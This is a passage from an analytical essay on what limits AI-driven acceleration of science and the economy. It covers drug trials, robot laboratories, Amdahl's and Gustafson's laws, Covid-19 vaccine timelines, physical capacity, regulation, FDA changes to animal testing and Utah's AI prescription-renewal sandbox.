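| Phase II | Whether the drug works in patients | 4 of 10 | About the same |

Too few of the drugs had finished phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval, to give a success rate.

With only 4 successes out of 10, the true phase II success rate could easily be anywhere between 12% and 74%. The companies may also have started with well-understood targets, which would make AI look better than it is. But Scannell and Bosley's argument makes the pattern plausible. A molecule can be safe and stable and bind well to its target, yet fail to help the patient because the target doesn't matter in the disease.

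Raising the success rate in phase I reduces testing less than it seems to. Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass phase I and 40% of those pass phase II. To get ten drugs through both, a company needs 50 phase I trials and 25 phase II trials. If AI raises the phase I success rate to 85%, the company needs only about 29 phase I trials but still needs 25 phase II trials, which are larger and take longer. To reduce that number, AI would have to predict which drug targets matter in people, and the most direct evidence about that comes from trials.

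### Robots that run the experiments

The alternative to simulation is to keep the physical experiments and make them faster and cheaper. OpenAI argues that the time each round of experiments takes holds back much of the life sciences, and that automated laboratories can shorten it. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a laboratory that OpenAI set up with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT‑5 proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and GPT‑5 used the results to choose the next mixtures.

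In two months the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, about 600 a day. Scientific American reports that the cost of making the protein fell by about 40% from an earlier benchmark set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal". The saving doesn't show how much cheaper research became, because it applies to making the protein rather than running the experiments.

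The Decoder points out that these results all came from one protein and one production system. When the team tried 12 other proteins, a standard test could detect only six of them. A physical experiment can therefore have low predictive validity too. If the protein people want behaves differently from the one tested, a robot that runs 36,000 tests has the same problem as a simulator that searches a billion candidates. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

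OpenAI reports that in another project, with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a common procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient over several rounds of real experiments. This is a better example of getting around a bottleneck, because the AI changed the procedure itself. A laboratory limited by how many copies it can make would need far fewer attempts, and would soon be limited by something else.

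Robot laboratories may matter most as a source of data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that models of cells improve when they learn from experiments that change a gene, and robots could run millions of these experiments. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, expects AI systems, specialised design models and automated laboratories to work in a loop, with each round of measurements improving the next round of designs. Cheaper experiments would then improve the simulators, which would reduce the number of experiments needed.

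This could work quickly for proteins in a dish, where a measurement takes days at most. It would work much more slowly for anything researchers can only learn from patients, since robots don't shorten a clinical trial.

### Which experiments simulation can remove

Simulation can replace an experiment when known physical laws or earlier tests already determine the answer closely enough. Examples include crashing the same truck at a different angle and exploding another warhead of a familiar design. Regulators or military commanders may still insist on the real test, but researchers would learn little from it.

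For protein binders and drug molecules, simulation only improves the selection of candidates to test. It can rule out thousands of hopeless ones, but it can't identify which of the last few dozen will work.

Simulation does not replace experiments meant to find something missing from the model. These include searches for genes that interact in surprising ways, phase II trials of drugs with new targets, and the measurements researchers need to build and check the simulator.

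How much a field gains from simulation depends on how it divides its time among different kinds of experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends 50 of its 100 weekly hours on experiments that simulation can remove, 40 on testing candidates and 10 on looking for the unexpected. If a simulator with a correlation of 0.5 cuts the testing of candidates thirtyfold, the same work takes a little over 11 hours, and the laboratory can do nearly nine times as much. A perfect simulator would increase output only to ten times the original. If the laboratory spends 50 hours looking for the unexpected instead of 10, even perfect simulation of everything else would only double its output.

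Simulation can replace more physical experiments as data accumulate. Protein designers went from testing 100,000 designs to testing a few dozen once they had enough known structures to train models on and good methods for using them. Cell biologists could make a similar reduction if robots supply the right data. AI can speed this up by designing more informative experiments and building better models from the results, but each new field has to begin with real measurements.

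## Waiting times, materials and physical limits

Some research is slow because it has to wait for biological processes. Robots can prepare thousands of samples overnight, but cells still take days to grow, and doctors may have to follow a patient for years to learn whether a treatment worked. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do, starting with the speed of the outside world. The others are missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from people (such as the law) and the laws of physics.

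### Which physical limits can move

AI can't get around the laws of physics by changing methods. No signal travels faster than light, and any computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information. But neither law limits the speed of most research today. Light could circle the Earth in about an eighth of a second, and existing chips use far more energy than the minimum.

Most waiting times come from a particular method, so researchers can avoid them by finding another. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and researchers can't shorten it however clever they are. But a biologist who can answer a question with yeast, which divides every couple of hours, doesn't need to wait for mice.

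Researchers often lack data because they lack the equipment to collect it. Amodei points out that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He suspects that greater intelligence would help them mainly by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

Complexity is harder to classify. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin any forecast. If errors grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 15 days. But not all complex systems are chaotic. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests that AI might learn to control processes whose patterns are too diffuse for people to grasp, as it learned to use language, and mentions turbulence as a possible example. Nobody knows in advance which systems AI could learn to control in this way. Sometimes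 people can also do without a forecast. For example, a farmer with a heated greenhouse doesn't need to know when the next frost will come.

### Amdahl's law in a drug programme

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), shows how much a fixed waiting time matters. If nobody can shorten a share s of the total time, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

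1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s.

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, six of which researchers spend observing patients. The other four go on finding the drug, planning the trials and analysing the results. The programme would speed up by these factors:

| | Other work takes 4 years | Other work takes 5 months | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years of observation | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
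| 2 years of observation | 1.7 | 4.1 | 5 |

In a ten-year programme with six years of observation, AI that did all the other work instantly would save four years. Cutting the observation to two years would save just as much, even without AI. Both changes together would shorten the programme to two years.

The share of time that researchers spend waiting varies a lot between projects. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Better thinking could have removed much of that delay.

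### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that a faster machine does the same job. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) replied that people usually give a faster machine a bigger job. His team at Sandia National Laboratories had run three engineering simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to happen in sequence, so Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between about 110 and 200 times. By enlarging the simulations to suit the number of processors, the team achieved speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021 times.

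They did this by making the simulations more detailed as they added processors. The sequential steps, such as loading the program, took about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. If s is the share of time that these steps take on the large machine, N processors do

N − (N − 1)·s

times as much work as one processor could do in the same time. With s at 1%, 1,024 processors do about 1,014 times as much.

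The same reasoning applies outside computing when people want more results and the fixed part doesn't grow with the amount of work. If a drug must be observed for six years, the observation takes six years whether a company is testing one drug or a hundred. If AI did the other work instantly, the company could finish a hundred programmes in six years, provided it could find enough patients and staff. That would greatly benefit medicine, but it wouldn't help somebody who has four years to live. Running many trials at once also wouldn't work for a disease with only 500 known patients, because the trials would compete for the same people.

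More work also doesn't always produce a proportionally bigger result, as *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) warned soon after Gustafson's paper. Suppose that doubling the detail of a weather simulation in all three dimensions also requires halving its time steps. The computer must then do 16 times as much work, so a machine a thousand times as fast can increase the detail less than sixfold. Similarly, a thousand times as much research may produce far fewer than a thousand times as many useful discoveries.

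### Experiments that have to follow one another

Many projects need several rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the last. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. He thinks some rounds are unavoidable because researchers can't deduce everything.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

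A laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting for results by running every experiment it might need at the same time. Suppose a project needs six month-long experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that determine the design of the next. Running all the possible experiments at once would shorten the project from six months to one, but it would take 111,111 experiments instead of six. If AI could narrow each set of ten results down to two, 63 experiments would be enough, as long as its predictions were right. This doesn't work if a later experiment needs something physical that an earlier one produces, such as a specially bred animal.

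AIs doing research also have to divide up the work and combine what they learn. Trammell expects them to be much better at this than people, since they can share code and start with the same knowledge, but he doubts that an unlimited number could work together usefully. In his model, an intelligence explosion depends partly on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If the tools don't keep up with the growing number of AIs, the explosion is slower, and if they fall far enough behind, it doesn't happen. Hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving groups of AI agents of increasing size the same research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

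### The Covid-19 vaccines

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), an article about the federal programme to speed up work on Covid-19. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year.

Moderna had the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine by mid-January 2020, according to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. It made its first batch on 7 February and gave the first injection on 16 March, according to *Vaccination is the most effective and best way to avoid the disease*. *A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry* dates the start of the phase III trial to 27 July and its first results to 16 November. Moderna applied for emergency authorisation two weeks later and received it in December.

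Moderna took about 320 days to get from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to its application for emergency use authorization, and 245 of those days passed between the first injection and the phase III results. If AI had designed and made the vaccine instantly but left the trials as they were, Moderna would have applied only about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the time saved compared with an ordinary vaccine came from changing how companies ran the trials.

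GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes these changes. Companies ran stages side by side, and every company that had begun a phase III trial by January 2021 did so before finishing phase I. One said it reviewed phase II data in three weeks before moving on, instead of the usual six months. At least half of the six companies in the programme began testing on people before they had finished certain animal studies. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government took on some of the financial risk. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

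Large trials also shortened the wait. The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine ran from 27 July to 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, and enrolled more than 43,000 people. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of Covid-19 among the vaccinated volunteers in the analysis and 162 in a control group of almost the same size. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, the trial would have needed about three years to record as many cases. The high infection rate also helped the trial finish quickly.

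The speed had drawbacks besides the expense. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines after trials had followed volunteers for a median of two months, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. Most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks, so this was a reasonable risk in a pandemic, but adding volunteers could not show in two months how well the vaccines would protect people after a year. A long-term blinded comparison would have been the best way to find out, but *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* explains that this became impossible once volunteers in the placebo groups could get the vaccine too.

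All six companies told GAO that earlier work on the same types of vaccine had helped them through key steps, and one could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies. Some of the waiting had therefore happened before 2020, so their example does not show that every ten-year programme could take one year.

Manufacturing then became the bottleneck. The programme had set out to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Too few factories could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

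### Testing a drug against ageing

Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months. The phase III trials alone took longer than that, so regulators would have had to rely on an early marker, such as antibodies in the volunteers' blood. An early marker is a measurement that changes sooner than the outcome people care about and is used in its place.

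Early markers matter most for ageing, where the outcome can take decades to appear. Suppose researchers need three rounds of trials to develop a drug that extends life, and each round takes 20 years. With a marker that responds within a year, they could finish all three rounds in three years. They could then start a 20-year trial to confirm the result. People willing to accept the risk could take the drug during that trial.

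The marker must predict the outcome accurately, even after a drug changes the marker. Grey hair, for example, predicts age quite well, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone younger. Amodei guesses that ageing research may most need reliable markers that drugs can't improve without affecting ageing itself.

AI could search decades-old blood samples for markers that predict a long life, since researchers already know what happened to many of the donors. To learn whether changing a marker lengthens life, researchers would still have to change it in people or animals and wait. A marker would help least with the first drug of a new kind, because nobody could be sure that it predicted how such a drug affects lifespan.

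Larger trials are an alternative, especially if the drug works well. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work. By the usual statistical standards, a trial with two equal groups needs about

31 / (ln r)²

deaths to detect a difference, where r is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that halves the death rate needs about 65 deaths, and one that cuts it by 10% needs about 2,800.

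A drug trial that measures survival does not have to last a lifetime. In a trial of 10,000 people in their seventies, 2% of whom would normally die each year, the benefit of a drug that halves the death rate could be detected in about five months. If the drug cuts the rate by 10%, the trial would take around 15 years, or 18 months with 100,000 people.

But this assumes that the drug starts working at once. If people have to take it from the age of 40 to stay healthy at 80, a bigger trial of 40-year-olds won't reveal the benefit any sooner. Similarly, if a drug causes cancer 15 years after the first dose, a two-year trial of a million people won't detect it unless there is an earlier warning sign. Researchers might know what sign to look for if they better understood how the drug works, but they could never be sure that they had thought of every kind of harm.

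### When physical capacity stays fixed

The vaccine makers had the right design but too few factories. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, expect a similar problem across the whole economy. They divide production into intelligence work, which people could do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery, classroom teaching and construction. They treat the two as complements, so output levels off if AI becomes abundant while physical capacity stays fixed. They call this intelligence saturation. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, compares it to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever but whose arm can still move only so fast.

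Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical and intelligence work, so one analysis uses 0.6, an estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing. At that value, unlimited intelligence would raise output about sixfold if physical work accounts for 30% of costs, and 2.8-fold if it accounts for half.

Some of the evidence for saturation is weak. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Both findings could equally reflect the slow reorganisation of work, and the chatbots were much less capable than today's AI. School closures during the pandemic are better evidence. Teachers had strong reasons to replace classrooms with video calls, but pupils in districts that taught remotely did significantly worse. However, the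 schools had little time to prepare, so this result is more informative about σ in the short run than in the long run.

Kording and Marinescu agree that the ceiling would disappear if technology made enough physical tasks virtual to push σ above 1. More physical capacity would raise the ceiling.

### How fast AI could build more capacity

Physical capacity has grown slowly so far. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital, which includes buildings and machinery, grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and by 2.9% in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would double in 24 years. According to a 2021 source, the average price of an industrial robot was over $100,000 in 1995 and was forecast to fall to about $20,000 by 2025. That is a halving every 13 years, while the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months.

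Optimists reply that AI can help build whatever is missing. Noahpinion says that chips and robots are ordinary capital, so an economy can produce more of them by reinvesting some of its output, but it can't produce more people that way. The blog predicts something like another industrial revolution, though not an explosion of output to infinity.

Judging by Kording and Marinescu's own numbers, this effect could be strong. Suppose buildings and machines wear out at 5% a year, so firms have to replace that much and add another 3% to achieve today's growth. If AI raised output sixfold and firms reinvested the same share of it, their yearly investment would equal almost half of the existing capital. After wear, capital would grow by more than 40% a year at first and double in about two years. Their main simulations hold physical capital fixed, though they note that investment would probably rise.

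A shortage of workers would soon limit the gains from adding machines. Physical production in the model needs both, again with σ at 0.6. If machines account for half its cost, unlimited machines would raise physical output only 2.8 times with the same workforce. If every office worker moved into a physical job, the physical workforce would more than triple, and so would the limit on physical output. Together with unlimited intelligence, these changes would cap total output at nearly 60 times today's level, which leaves room for decades of very fast growth.

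Robots that could replace physical workers would remove the bottleneck in physical work. A commenter on Kording's post argues that if robots are limited mainly by a lack of intelligence, which some evidence suggests, sufficiently capable AI should speed up robotics almost as much as intellectual work. AI could then make existing robots much more useful without waiting for factories to build new ones. A machine that now works 40 hours a week could also do four times as much if AI kept it running day and night. Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will replace all physical labour, partly because complex robots are expensive.

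Computing power is one kind of physical capacity that can grow quickly when investors want it badly enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year. Computing becomes only about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so most of that growth must have come from using more chips or running them for longer. No industry can keep that up for long. If a company started by spending $100 billion and tripled the amount every year, within seven years it would be spending more than the world now produces in a year. Computing power can therefore keep growing at the present pace only if chips become much cheaper or the economy becomes much larger.

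The supply of materials may be slower to expand than factories, because somebody has to find and extract them. Even when there is plenty of ore, refining it can take a lot of practical knowledge. Noahpinion gives the example of rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning how to separate them cheaply, and much of what they know isn't written down. The blog suggests that refiners elsewhere could fit their plants and workers with sensors, so that AI could study the process and keep proposing small improvements to test. In its hypothetical case, companies improve their processes five times as fast as they do now. At that rate, four decades of learning would still take eight years.

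## Laws, institutions and people who must agree

A company that has learned to refine rare earths still needs planning permission to build a refinery. Laws and the need for other people's consent can hold up production, as a shortage of machines can, but they require different workarounds.

When a step is only technically necessary, anything that does the same job can replace it, as yeast can sometimes replace mice in experiments. A legal requirement, however, applies to the step itself. Where only a licensed doctor may prescribe, an AI system that chose medicines better than any doctor still couldn't issue a prescription. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between doctors' signatures and everything else is then zero, and only a change in the law can raise it. Lawmakers could make that change quickly and without any new invention, but they can't remove a biological limit such as the length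 of a mouse's pregnancy.

Many rules cover only part of a process. If the law requires only that a doctor decide on and sign each repeat prescription, AI can read the patient's records, so the doctor can handle many more patients. To go faster than that, the doctor would have to spend less time on each decision, and at some point the signature would no longer protect patients.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calls a rule requiring human supervision in courtrooms or hospitals an "artificial bottleneck". Such a rule is artificial in that people made it, but they may have had a good reason.

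### Working within the rules

In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler suggests several lawful ways to reduce delays from regulation. For example, AI could design products to meet the rules from the start, so that companies don't have to fix them later, and could help fill in government forms.

Using AI to prepare applications speeds up only the applicant's side. Suppose a factory takes two years to get a permit, with six months to prepare the application, six to correct it, and twelve for the agency's review and a public consultation. A perfect application written overnight would halve the total, but the applicant couldn't cut it below a year. If AI makes applying easy for everybody, the agency's queue may also grow. Opponents can use AI too. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could write a 1,000-page objection to a planning application in five minutes,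 and that somebody then has to respond to it. Officials could use AI to read all this, if the law allows it. But better paperwork doesn't produce the evidence that some rules require, such as clinical trial results.

A company can also choose products that fall outside the rules, as Drexler says most AI products so far do. It might sell software that helps patients prepare questions for their doctor but doesn't prescribe. How much this helps depends on how much of what people want lies outside the rules. According to The Gradient, regulation and complicated physical processes hold back growth in housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up over a third of US GDP. If a third of the economy could not grow at all and everything else became unlimited, total output would rise to at most 3 times its current level at σ = 0.5, or 1.6 times at σ = 0.3, assuming that nobody moved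 between sectors.

Drexler also suggests moving tasks that aren't tied to a place to a country with more suitable rules. This works for chip design or data analysis but not for housing, because a house has to stand where its owner wants to live, and the local council decides whether to allow it. It partly works for drugs, since a company can often run a trial abroad but needs approval in each country where it wants to sell.

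He leaves out the most direct route, persuading lawmakers to change the rule. AI could collect the evidence and draft the new law. Whether lawmakers agree often depends less on the quality of the argument than on who would lose from the change.

### Known solutions that nobody adopts

In The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue that social and political barriers stop people from relieving many of the main constraints on growth, even though they already have the knowledge and technology to do so. For example, drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median wage, although technology that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Government agencies repeatedly ask people to write the same personal details on paper forms. Enthusiasts in 1954 expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's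 energy has been stagnant since the 1990s. Ramani and Wang also cite research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries use new technologies explain a large part of the differences in their incomes.

Resistance lasted for decades in these cases, but it might not if the reward for change were much larger. Driverless trains would save London some wages, which is little compared with what advanced AI might offer. Nuclear power is a better precedent because cheap electricity would have been worth a great deal, though both politics and high construction costs held it back.

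The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, describes a talk by an AI engineer who thought highly capable AI could bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay higher bills, water workers fear losing their jobs to automation, shopkeepers don't want anyone to dig up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. Some cities also have armed gangs that buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

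Many cities have built water systems despite opposition, and AI could make agreement easier by lowering the cost. If a system is worth $150 million to residents and costs $140 million, the city has only $10 million left to compensate the people who lose from it. If better engineering cuts the cost to $90 million, the city has $60 million. But the workers have to believe that the city will pay them, and better engineering can't make a government trustworthy. Cheaper pipes wouldn't win over the gangs either, who profit from the shortage itself.

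It is also uncertain how much regulation slows growth overall. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reviews the evidence in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. One study found that federal regulation alone cannot explain why American businesses have become less dynamic. Another found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections, and much less likely to innovate. Removing rules might therefore achieve less than Ramani and Wang's examples suggest, especially if powerful firms can get new ones written.

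### Slow adoption where mistakes hurt people

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast AI methods improve, because products take time to develop and organisations take time to change. They also give a reason to want some of the delay. Where mistakes have serious consequences, safety further limits how fast AI can be adopted, and regulators often enforce that limit.

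Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in use. Another possible reason is that complicated models may predict these outcomes hardly any better than simple ones.

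Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. AI auditors might have found this mistake by examining the model's inputs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to improve. Until it does, a rule that requires testing in real hospitals protects patients from tools that do well only in their developers' tests.

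Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that some knowledge can come only from experiments on people or organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic policies. Societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't. This argument applies much less to fields such as mathematics, where a failed attempt harms nobody.

### "A billion little bottlenecks"

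In *The Great Inflection*, a debate published in 2023, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would then be at least ten times as fast as over the past century for a decade or more. Clancy gave 10% to 20% because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down together, though he doesn't think any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth.

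Many bottlenecks are legal. In the United States, a carmaker usually has to sell through dealers. Builders need planning permission and often an environmental assessment, and drug companies need clinical trials. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but through slow and messy democratic politics.

The more obstacles a new process faces, the less likely it is to overcome them all. Suppose a new way of building homes requires 20 separate rule changes, and each has a 95% chance of happening within ten years. If the chances are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will happen in time. Builders might redesign the process to need only five of the changes, which would raise the chance to 77%. A single law could also make several changes at once.

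Besiroglu replied that the value of advanced AI would create powerful incentives to remove or bypass restrictions, stronger than those for most technologies that regulation has held back. He also expected restrictions on AI itself to become harder to enforce, because he estimated that the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. He warned that if AI makes most human labour worthless, workers may lose political influence, and the people who profit from AI could shape the rules.

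Clancy answered that these arguments assume AI is already very powerful. If shortages of data or slow experiments keep it weaker, it creates less wealth, and lawmakers have less reason to change anything. He also thinks that much of politics is zero-sum, so giving both sides better AI might produce only an arms race.

The incentive to reform can grow before AI becomes extremely powerful. As other things become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their budgets on whatever regulation keeps scarce, which gives voters a growing reason to complain. But some people benefit from scarcity. A strict planning law makes homes expensive for buyers and valuable for owners, who can vote against reform.

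### Competition between countries

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year, because a country that restricts AI would risk falling behind its rivals economically and militarily. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control rather than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has been imperfect, and more countries have acquired the bomb despite it.

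The pressure depends on how much faster the rivals grow. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one keeps rules that hold its growth to 2% a year. If the other grows at 4%, its economy will be about a fifth larger after ten years, a gap governments have often tolerated. At 30%, it would be 11 times as large, which few governments could ignore. Clancy's objection therefore applies to countries too, because competition would be strongest once an explosion had begun somewhere and would do much less to start one.

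Erdil and Besiroglu also offer a historical example. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Workers and machinery left anyway, and by the 1840s, when England repealed the bans, people saw them as futile. But those bans were meant to keep a technology from other countries, whereas rules about who may treat patients or build houses apply to hospitals and builders at home, which can lose their licences. England's failure suggests that no country could keep AI from the rest of the world for long, but it is weak evidence about how long such rules could delay the use of AI in a country's own hospitals.

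In 2026 the US government restricted AI despite its rivalry with China. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare title describes what followed as licensing in practice.

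Both sides of the debate can use this case. The government acted despite competition, but the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. Even an interruption that short can discourage redesign, because a company that had rebuilt its work around one of those models would have had to manage without it. Such a company has a reason to keep enough staff to do the job the old way.

The European Union has moved in the other direction, at least for now, by delaying part of its AI Act. The Act imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices, and the first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies will still have to meet them unless the EU changes the law again.

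### Replacing animal tests

Using cell cultures in place of live animals, which is Amodei's example, requires a change in regulation as well as in science. Drug companies have traditionally had to show that a new drug is safe in animals before they test it on people. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law that also recognised other methods.

In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, announced a plan to reduce animal testing. The plan began with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each bind to a particular target (FDA, 2025). *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* proposes moving step by step to validated alternatives, including computer models and small devices that imitate human organs. The agency wanted animal studies to become the exception within three years, according to *FDA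 Accelerates Approvals to Reduce Animal Testing* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

On 21 September 2026 the agency changed its regulations to match the 2022 law. It replaced terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", so that nobody would think animals were the only acceptable way to show that a drug was safe, and published 25 examples of alternative methods in use (FDA, 2026). The campaign group Rise for Animals points out in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) that advocates had waited nearly four years for this. It took that long even though Congress had already agreed and the change imposed no new costs on drug companies. Some members had introduced another bill to make the agency carry out the first one. AI that wrote the new text in a minute would have barely shortened that wait.

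The new rule doesn't change the standard of evidence, so a company that wants to skip an animal study still has to show that its alternative gives good enough evidence of safety. The bottleneck is now mostly the technical problem of predictive validity, or how well a test's results match what happens in patients. AI can help more with this than with the legal problem. But RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that experts who reviewed the plan's first year found it hard to expand the new methods and to get other countries to agree on them. A company selling its drug in a country that still expects animal data has to do the animal study anyway, which removes most of the saving.

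### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has waived the requirement for a human decision in some prescription renewals. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah officials can suspend state laws for promising AI products, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the company Doctronic started using AI to renew prescriptions there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, except controlled and addictive drugs.

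The waiver works in stages. At first, a doctor has to authorise every renewal. Later, doctors will check 10% of cases, and finally they will make only random checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months, all from the first stage. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. The AI didn't recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of these decisions were too cautious.

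Doctors now look at every request. If the next stage required them to see only the 280 in every 1,000 that the AI doesn't approve and a tenth of the other 720, they would look at 352, so the same doctors could handle 2.8 times as many requests. Even with no checks on approved renewals, they could handle only 3.6 times as many, because the AI would still refer so many patients to them. The main limit would then be how cautiously the AI approves renewals, rather than the law.

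The evidence on safety is encouraging but limited. The Utah office had heard of no serious incidents after about three months, though outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefit. The sample was also too small to rule out rare harm. If 1,000 renewals cause no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 injuries in a million renewals.

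Doctors' representatives objected to how the state made the decision as well as to the risk. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Eleven board members asked the state to halt it. The state refused but has since set up a joint working group with the board. It is unclear whether Doctronic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. If it does, the state can't waive that requirement.

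Utah has nevertheless expanded its experiment. In October it approved AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other new trials, one of prescription refills and one of care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

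This is an example of the choice of jurisdiction Drexler describes. Doctronic picked Utah partly for its sandbox, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah has only about 1% of the US population, so the direct effect on healthcare is tiny. The trial matters more because its results could persuade lawmakers elsewhere, who would otherwise have only predictions to look at. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the other states with sandboxes, and describes a proposed federal law that would allow waivers of up to ten years.

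### Too many papers for people to judge

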